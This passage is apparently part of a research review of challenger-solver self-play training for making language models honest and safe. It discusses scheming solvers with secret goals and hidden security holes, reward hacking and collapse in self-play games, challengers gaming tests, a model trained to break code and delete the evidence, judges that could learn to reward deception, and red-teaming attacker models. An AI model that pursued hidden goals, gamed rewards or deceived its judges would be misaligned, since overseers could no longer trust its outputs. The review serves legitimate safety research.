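One author first replied that good answers may far outnumber bad ones. If 99 of 100 high-scoring programs are clean, a solver that chooses uniformly among them writes an insecure one only 1% of the time, so always writing clean programs is close to the equilibrium. Ryan answered that this argument relies on the ideal, uniform equilibrium, which the restriction to short prompts was supposed to make unnecessary. The author agreed that the restricted game is significantly different.

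The author then argued that the challenger would treat the two properties differently, because it gains most from narrow properties that allow only what the solver rarely does. If the solver is already benign, most such properties would concern harmless structural details, such as whether a research proposal draws on a particular paper. If the solver favours one secret goal, the challenger would choose properties that allow few of the answers serving that goal. The solver would then have to spread its answers over many goals, and would struggle to pursue the same goal across tasks.

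How much this reply rescues depends on what the developer needs. The author distinguished three aims:

| Aim | What the solver must do | What the author thought of the prospects |
|---|---|---|
| No collapse onto a few answers | Cover almost all reasonable answers | Not too hard |
| No consistent side goal | Spread any flaws over many different goals | Not too hard |
| Few bad answers of any kind | Rarely serve any harmful goal | Doubtful for hidden flaws in code |

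The author acknowledged that the doubt about the third aim was essentially Ryan's point. So in the reply, the author defends the game as a way to stop flaws from working together, but gives little reason to think it would remove the flaws. Even the weaker aims depend on an intuition that one answer can't satisfy many harmful properties at once without looking bad.

### Staying close to what a person would write

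Ryan preferred to compare the model with people. The developer stops the model partway through an answer and has a person continue it as effectively and safely as they can. A second model learns to imitate these continuations, and training then penalises the first model for departing from the imitator. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the model's probabilities $\pi(y)$ with the imitator's $h(y)$:

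$$D=\sum_y \pi(y)\log_2\frac{\pi(y)}{h(y)}$$

Suppose the imitator writes the insecure program one time in a thousand and the clean one otherwise. The two methods then give this behaviour very different scores.

| The model's behaviour | Games won against the best challenger | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Always writes the clean program | 0% | 0.001 bits |
| Writes each program half the time | 50% | 4.0 bits |
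| Always writes the insecure program | 0% | 10.0 bits |

The game treats the two programs alike, while the penalty discourages whatever a careful person would rarely do. Ryan expected the penalty to catch many attempts at exploitation, since they would probably look odd by human standards.

The author at first took this for a penalty on the wording of answers, with the same weaknesses as an entropy bonus, but withdrew that objection after reading the proposal. The author still objected that the method needs a steady supply of people who can continue the model's work, and so may hold the model back once it surpasses them. Pfau and Irving have in mind AI systems that do AI research at a very high level, and they don't want to assume that such people are available for that work. The author could imagine preferring Ryan's method if capable enough people were cheaply available. A developer could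 replace the human imitator with an ordinary base model, but Ryan pointed out that a base model might be far less capable than people, or might itself be scheming.

### Whether language models can randomise

The equilibrium requires the solver to choose unpredictably. Language models often choose very predictably, even though they draw each word partly at random.

Further training seems to be part of the cause. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) compared Llama 3.1 base models with versions trained to follow instructions and suit people's preferences. When asked for ten random numbers, the base models repeated numbers at a rate closest to that of a real random generator. The study also had the models play rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek against an opponent that knew the probability of each of their moves, as a well-trained challenger would.

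In *Do Language Models Mix?* (November 2026), Foster separated two skills that a solver needs, choosing the right probabilities and acting on them. To test the second, Foster told six models to choose one letter with a stated probability and another letter the rest of the time, and repeated the request in fresh conversations. When the probabilities were unequal, models that reasoned before answering almost always picked the more likely letter. Gemma 4 did so in all 3,840 replies, even when the other letter was supposed to come up a third of the time.

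When the models could see their earlier choices, a new pattern replaced the old one. Over ten decisions at even odds, all 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, so an opponent who had seen the first nine choices would know the tenth. Fair coin tosses would split evenly in about 12 of 48 sequences.

Foster then gave the models a tool that returns a random number. The errors in the table are the average gaps, in percentage points, between the stated and actual frequencies. Even with perfect randomising, the error would be about 2.5 points for the first three models and 1.3 for the others, which answered more often.

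| Model | Error without the tool | Error with the tool | Could an opponent profit in a game, even with the tool available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | No clear gain |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | No clear gain |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | Yes |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 | Yes |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | Yes |

The last column comes from a game in which one player wants to match the other's choice and the other wants to differ. Foster raised the first player's prize for matching on one option, called Top. In equilibrium that player should still choose Top half the time, because the opponent could exploit any other frequency. Without the tool, the models chose Top in at least 95% of replies when the prize was highest. Some worked out the equilibrium correctly but didn't follow it. In one reply, Gemma 4 wrote that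 it should be flipping a coin, then continued "But since I have to pick one" and chose Top.

The tool helped only when models used it, and Gemma 4 drew a random number in just 7% of its decisions in the games with the larger prizes. Against the four models marked "yes", an opponent that exploited their habits could earn about 4 to 14% more than at equilibrium.

*Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025) had already tested the decision to randomise on its own. Two models each had seven horses of different speeds and raced them one at a time, using each horse once. Choosing at random among the remaining horses is an equilibrium, and in every round a program offered each model a randomly chosen horse. Of the five models tested, the weaker ones mostly ignored the offer. The stronger ones followed it more often when told that random choice was the equilibrium, but against weaker opponents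 they went back to predictable play that exploited the opponent's habits. A solver in the property game could do the same, since it has no reason to randomise against a predictable challenger.

These experiments used existing models that were prompted but not trained for the task, so they show how a solver would behave at the start of training but not what it could learn. Supplying random numbers from outside wouldn't be enough to solve the problem. A developer could ask the solver for ten answers and have a program pick one at random, but a misaligned solver could make all ten serve its secret goal.

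### No known training experiment

No published experiment appears to train models on the property game. In May 2025, Pfau and Irving said they would soon publish a possible evaluation protocol and datasets. That August, *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where both worked, listed a test protocol and a simple benchmark for the exploitable search problem among its research questions. The institute knew of no earlier work on either. It also asked whether GFlowNets, entropy bonuses, KL penalties or "diversity games" could solve the problem. Pfau's forum posts up to June 2026 include no follow-up on the game.

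In that month Irving and Pfau helped found Sequent, a non-profit that studies alignment theory. Its founders wrote that a method like debate is useless if its equilibria are safe but practical training can't reach them. The same standard applies to the property game, whose equilibrium requires a kind of randomness that current models can't produce without help.

When a commenter asked how close the game was to restraining a mildly superhuman system, a co-author described an experiment that would be fairly convincing. Researchers would first train a model to imitate code with security holes, then train it on the game. The method would pass if the model ended up writing security holes no more often than it did before the imitation training, after a number of game-training steps roughly proportional to the number of bad examples it had imitated. The experiment would also test Ryan's objection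 that the game rewards flawed and clean programs equally. If he is right, the rate of security holes should stop falling well before it reaches its original level.

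## What happens when challengers and solvers are trained together

Researchers have trained challengers and solvers together in several games besides the property game, mostly to make models more capable rather than more honest. Their experiments are still relevant to honesty because they show what can go wrong when a challenger's reward depends on the solver's failures.

### The basic loop

A challenger can keep supplying a model with new training problems when people can't write enough of them. Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, used one small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, for both roles. A special prompt tells it to write an instruction that will stress-test another model. Without that prompt, it answers instructions as usual. Each round has four steps:

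1. The challenger writes several instructions.
2. The solver writes $G$ answers to each.
3. A reward model, which predicts how much people would like an answer, scores them all.
4. Training favours answers that beat the average for their instruction, and instructions whose answers scored worse than average.

If $R(q,a)$ is the score of answer $a$ to instruction $q$, and $\bar V$ is the average of $V(q)$ over all the instructions, then

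$$V(q)=\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G}R(q,a_j)\qquad A_{\text{solver}}=R(q,a)-V(q)\qquad A_{\text{challenger}}=\bar V-V(q)$$

Here $A$ measures how strongly training pushes the model towards an output. Suppose the solver's answers to three instructions have average scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The challenger's values of $A$ are −0.3, 0 and +0.3, so it learns to write more instructions like the third. If the solver gives an answer to the third instruction that scores 0.5, its $A$ is +0.2, although 0.5 would be well below average on the first.

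The instructions did get harder. After 500 iterations, the challenger generated a question about how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. After 1,000, it generated a request to design a submarine that could dive to 100 metres on one 12-litre scuba tank of air. The solver produced a design with a warning that this might be impossible, but it gave the pressure at that depth as about 1,000 times the pressure at sea level, when it is about 11 times. The reward model scores how good an answer seems, so the solver can win without getting its facts right.

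In some runs, the game degenerated into what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python code, whether or not that helped. They fixed this by having the original model grade each exchange out of seven for clarity and usefulness, and adding the grade to both players' rewards. The game is then no longer zero-sum, since both players gain from a clear instruction with a good answer. They found that training could then continue more or less indefinitely.

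GPT-4o then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. The trained model won 40.6% of the comparisons, about the same as a second model trained on an existing set of instructions (40.9%). A model compared with itself would win a third, since another third would be ties. Self-play also raised the second model's win rate to 43.1% with the quality grade, but lowered it to 40.0% without the grade. These figures measure which answers GPT-4o judged better, so they are weak evidence about honesty.

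### How a challenger can win while the solver learns nothing

Scores are more reliable for software, because a program can run the tests. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to break and repair real software. As challenger, the model removes code or undoes old changes, then deletes or weakens the tests that would expose the damage. As solver, it gets the broken code and the original versions of those tests, and has to make all the tests pass. Automatic checks confirm that the tests passed before the damage and failed after it, and that every changed file contributes to the bug.

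If $s$ is the share of the solver's eight attempts that fix the bug, the challenger's reward is

$$r=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the bug fails the checks}\\-0.8 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s=1\\1-1.8s & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This seems to favour bugs that the solver almost never fixes. But eight attempts can't distinguish a very hard bug from an impossible one. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, all eight fail about two-thirds of the time and the challenger gets −0.8. For a valid bug that the solver fixes with probability $p$, the average reward is

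$$R(p)=1-1.8p-1.8(1-p)^8$$

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Challenger's average reward |
|---|---|
| 5% | −0.28 |
| 10% | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.34 |
| 26% | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0.09 |
| 80% | −0.44 |

Wei and colleagues estimate that the success rate that is best for the challenger is around 0.2, but the formula peaks at about 0.26. With 16 attempts, the peak would fall to about 0.17, because a rare success would be more likely to show up.

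An appendix shows that a clever enough challenger could hold the solver at this rate forever by writing a test that ignores the code and passes at random a quarter of the time. A rule against random tests wouldn't help much, because the test could scramble the text of the solver's code into a number and pass or fail the code according to that number. If the challenger couldn't change the tests, it could instead plant a random failure in the program and make the program too confusing for the solver to find the failure. The solver would still succeed sometimes, but only by luck, so it would have nothing to learn.

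A challenger without this much freedom could still get stuck on one kind of problem. If the solver is learning long multiplication, the challenger can keep adding digits until the solver's success rate gives it the best reward. It can also chain problems together. A solver that gets each step right 70% of the time completes a chain of four about 24% of the time. If the solver improves to 90% per step, the challenger can lengthen the chain to 13, which brings the success rate back to about 25%. The challenger keeps earning its best reward while the solver practises one narrow skill.

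Wei and colleagues recommend limiting self-play because the challenger's best strategy can be useless to the solver. They would base the challenger's problems on varied real code and keep its behaviour close to its original instructions. More self-play is safe in Go because the whole aim there is to beat a strong opponent.

They did not observe these strategies in training. Their challenger seems to have learned little from the success rate, since a reward based only on whether the bug was valid worked almost as well. They suspect that one noisy number gives the challenger too little information about what makes a bug hard. They did see a simpler failure, in which the challenger made trivial one-line changes, such as turning a 0 into a 1, when it was prompted only to create a bug. Telling it to remove large pieces of code or reverse past changes produced better training problems.

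With those instructions, self-play raised the model's score by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two sets of real software problems. Self-play also beat training on problems that people had written or selected. Training only the challenger made the model worse at repairs, and training only the solver on bugs from earlier runs worked less well than training both.

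The result for honesty is mixed. The system restores the original test files before it grades a repair, so the solver can't win by editing them, which is the cheating that Li and colleagues described in badly configured environments. But the same model practises breaking programs and removing the evidence. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that people could misuse this ability to produce vulnerable or misleading code. Their benchmarks measure repairs, so they wouldn't show whether this behaviour carries over to the model's other work.

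### Posing a problem and solving one

A challenger needs to write problems that are hard but still have a solution. *The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026) tested this ability in duels between 18 existing models. Each puzzle is a Python function, and a solution is any input that makes it return `True`. The challenger has to submit a solution along with the puzzle. If that solution fails, the opponent gets the point. If it works and the opponent also solves the puzzle, the round is a draw. The challenger scores only when its own solution works and the opponent doesn't find one.

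Proposers failed to score in 83.7% of 12,852 rounds. The opponent solved the puzzle in 55.6% of all rounds, and the proposer's own solution was wrong in 28.2%.

| Model | Opponents' valid puzzles solved | Rounds won as proposer | Proposals with a wrong solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 60.4% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.6% | 38.2% | 9.7% |
| GPT-5.5, low reasoning effort | 89.3% | 9.5% | 66.4% |
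| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.9% | 11.6% | 51.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.5% | 1.8% | 3.2% |

Henniger and Poesia conclude that creating good puzzles is much harder for models than solving them. The scoring exaggerates the gap, because a proposer can win only when another model fails. If every model became better at solving, every proposer's win rate would fall even if its puzzles stayed the same. The proposers' errors are more direct evidence that models have difficulty posing problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, posed Fermat's famous problem of finding large whole numbers $u$ and $v$ with $u^2-61v^2=1$. Its theory was correct, but it made a multiplication mistake. DeepSeek V3.2 built a puzzle around a 12-digit secret number, but the number 1 also solved it.

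The wrong solutions also show why a training loop needs a way to reject broken problems. Python can do this for the puzzles by running them. The property game also requires the challenger to produce its own answer, but for a task such as advising on research, no program could check whether that answer was good.

### Keeping broken problems out of training

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, tested how much this filtering matters. Their challenger writes a short Python program with an input, and the solver predicts what the program will print. The filter admits a problem only if the program runs and prints the same thing twice. They trained the solver with one of two rewards:

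- The first pays for matching the program's true output.
- The second pays for agreement. The solver answers 16 times, and each answer earns the share of the 16 that match it.

The challenger gets a higher reward when the solver fails. In some runs the researchers judged failure against the true output, and in others against the output the challenger claimed. They repeated the experiment in a tiny made-up language in which each program has exactly one possible output, a whole number. The table shows the solver's accuracy after training.

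| Challenger's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Python, filter on | Python, filter off | Made-up language, filter on | Made-up language, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True output | True output | 71% | 0.2% | 61% | 50% |
| Claimed output | True output | not run | 0.6% | not run | 58% |
| True output | Agreement | 67% | 0.2% | 63% | 38% |
| Claimed output | Agreement | 67% | 0.7% | 60% | 18% |

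Before training, accuracy was about 14% in Python and 53% in the made-up language. Every version improved with the filter, but every Python version collapsed without it.

The agreement reward fails because a unanimous mistake earns a higher reward than a correct majority. Suppose a program prints 7. If 12 of the 16 answers are 7, each correct answer earns 0.75, but if all 16 answers are 0, each earns 1. Without the filter, the solver was earning nearly the full reward within about 200 training steps, with almost no correct answers. Prover-verifier games could fail in the same way, since Kirchner and colleagues suggested using agreement between solutions where no answer key exists.

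The Python training runs also failed when solvers were rewarded for the true output. The challenger filled the training data with programs whose output can change from one execution to the next, for example because Python may list the members of a set in a different order. The made-up language rules out such programs, which is part of what the filter does, and solvers rewarded for true outputs in that language stayed near their starting accuracy.

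Pu and colleagues also found that, with no filter and a solver rewarded for agreement, the Python collapse came sooner when the challenger had access to the true outputs. They think the challenger's cleaner programs made it easier for the solver to settle on a shared wrong answer. In the made-up language, however, accuracy under the same conditions ended higher with access to the true outputs than without it (38% against 18%), so this access may not always be harmful.

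When the filter let through even 5% of the bad problems, the gap between reward and accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on separate test problems barely changed. Test accuracy was still 65% when the filter let through 20%, but it was only 0.4% at 40%. A broader average that included other kinds of coding problem still looked normal at 40%, so a developer watching only that average would have missed the collapse.

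All these runs used one 4-billion-parameter model, so the thresholds may not apply to other models. The filter also checks only that a question has a definite answer. Running a program twice can settle that, but no similar check exists for many questions that call for human judgement.

### Training the judge as well

For open-ended questions, most systems fall back on a judge. If the judge never changes, the solver eventually learns everything the judge can teach it. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, therefore train the judge alongside the other two players. They have no human labels for this, so they use pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the system produced it:

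- The solver's answer should beat the challenger's answer to the same problem, because only the solver has practised answering.
- An answer assembled from the solver's work on smaller parts of the problem should beat one that the solver wrote in a single attempt.

The judge learns to score the first answer in each pair above the second, which assumes that the first is better. To check how often this was true, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers. It rated the solver's answer better than the challenger's 87.9% of the time at first and about 66% later, when the problems had become hard for both. It rated the assembled answer better only 21.1% of the time in the first iteration, so most of those labels were probably wrong. That figure was above half from the fourth iteration and later reached 70 to 80%.

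With a 4-billion-parameter solver, ten iterations of training raised the average score on tests with checkable answers from 44.9 to 54.4 when the judge was also trained, and to 52.7 when the judge was fixed. On tests of open-ended writing and instructions, the score rose from 9.6 to 20.8 with the trained judge and to 16.4 with the fixed one. The two versions improved at a similar rate for three iterations, and then the fixed-judge version levelled off. Training the judge clearly helped, but training only the challenger and solver produced most of the improvement.

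A judge trained this way could also learn to prefer deception. The first kind of label marks the solver's answer as better regardless of its content. If the solver became more persuasive and less truthful, its answers would still be labeled better, and the judge would learn to reward them. Unlike the prover-verifier games, J-Zero has no answer key to correct this. Its judge also began as a reward model trained on people's preferences, so the system did not start entirely without human data. The researchers tested it only with challengers and solvers of up to 8 billion parameters.

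### True claims and subtly false ones

The solver in Qiu, Zeng and colleagues' *DUEL* (2026) does much the same job as a verifier. The challenger looks at an image and writes a true claim about it, then changes the claim slightly to make it false. The solver sees the image with each claim separately and says yes or no. The challenger gains when the solver does badly, and it also earns a bonus for keeping the two claims similar:

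$$\text{bonus}=e^{-5d}$$

Here $d$ is the share of the words that differ. Suppose a chart shows that sales rose in 2019 but fell in 2020. The challenger could write "Sales rose in 2019 but fell in 2020" as the true claim, then change the last word to 2021 to make the false one. One word in eight differs, so the bonus is 0.54 before weighting. If every word differed, it would be less than 0.01. Because the claims are so similar, the solver can't spot the false one by how unlikely it sounds and has to look at the chart.

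Training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on eight visual reasoning tests from 64.6% to 66.0%. Pairing true claims with similar false ones mattered most. When the challenger wrote its false claims without reference to the true ones, accuracy on a test about charts was 82.7% instead of 85.5%, below the 83.4% the model scored before training.

DUEL comes closer than the other capability games to training honesty, because the solver has to accept true claims and reject false ones. But no person or outside program checks the labels. If the challenger misreads the image and labels a false claim as true, a solver that correctly rejects the claim loses the point. The challenger gains from such mistakes, so the rules reward it for making more of them. The solver could then do better by learning to predict the challenger's labels than by learning what the image shows. The improvement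 on outside tests suggests that most labels were right in these runs, though a longer or more intense competition might change that.

### Attackers and defenders

In safety training, the challenger becomes an attacker that tries to get harmful answers from a defender. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) use one model for both roles in a zero-sum game called Self-RedTeam. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewords it without changing its purpose. The defender loses points for giving a harmful answer or refusing a harmless request, so it can't win by refusing everything.

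They prove that a simplified version of this game has only safe equilibria. Suppose a refusal earns the defender 0 and an unsafe answer earns less than 0. At equilibrium the defender must average at least 0, because it could get 0 by refusing every time. If even one prompt could draw an unsafe answer, the attacker would send only that prompt and push the average below 0. So at equilibrium, no prompt can draw an unsafe answer.

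"Safe" in this proof means that a reward model gives the answer a score of at least 0, so the guarantee depends on how accurate that model is. The actual training adds other rewards and may never reach equilibrium. Still, the method reduced the success rate of attacks by up to 95% in models that already had safety training. Training both roles together produced attacks that were 17.8% more varied than those from an attacker trained against a fixed defender.

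*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that under a zero-sum reward, the attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a safe one. The attacker then has little reason to find prompts that draw out real harm. In the paper's own game, AdvGame, the attacker wins only if the defender treats a harmful request as harmless or a harmless one as harmful.

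| Request | What earns the defender a reward | What earns the attacker a reward in a zero-sum game | What earns the attacker a reward in AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Helping | Any unhelpful response, including gibberish | A response that steers away from the request |
| Harmful | Steering towards safe, related information | Any response that does this badly, including gibberish | Helping with the request |

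A judge model compares two responses at a time and picks the one that better fits the table, because models are more reliable at choosing between two answers than at scoring each one. If only one of two rewordings keeps the purpose of the original request, that one wins automatically, so the attacker can't succeed by swapping a harmful request for a harmless one.

Paulus and colleagues also use separate models for the two roles. They argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is unsafe to release as a defender. OpenAI's sneaky prover raises a similar concern, since it shared its weights with the helpful prover. There was also a practical reason for separate models. A Llama model with safety training refused to write attacks, so the researchers used a version with its refusals removed as the attacker and trained an ordinary one as the defender.

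In theory, AdvGame has exactly one equilibrium if training penalises each model for drifting from its original behaviour. The defender's ideal response to a given prompt doesn't depend on how often the attacker sends it. The attacker is useful because it chooses which prompts the defender practises on, and real training can't cover every prompt. However, the judge and the original model determine which response is ideal, so reaching the equilibrium wouldn't guarantee safety.

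AdvGame made Qwen2.5-7B noticeably harder to attack while keeping or improving its accuracy on ordinary tasks. Paulus and colleagues report that the model achieved the best results to date on HarmBench, a standard test of harmful requests, and was more resistant than earlier defended models to attackers that adapt to their target. Their trained attacker also works against other models, so it is useful for safety testing but could also be misused.

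These results are the clearest evidence so far that challenger-solver training can improve robustness, but neither game directly rewards truth. A defender could give a false reason for refusing a dangerous request and still win, as long as the judge found the response safe.
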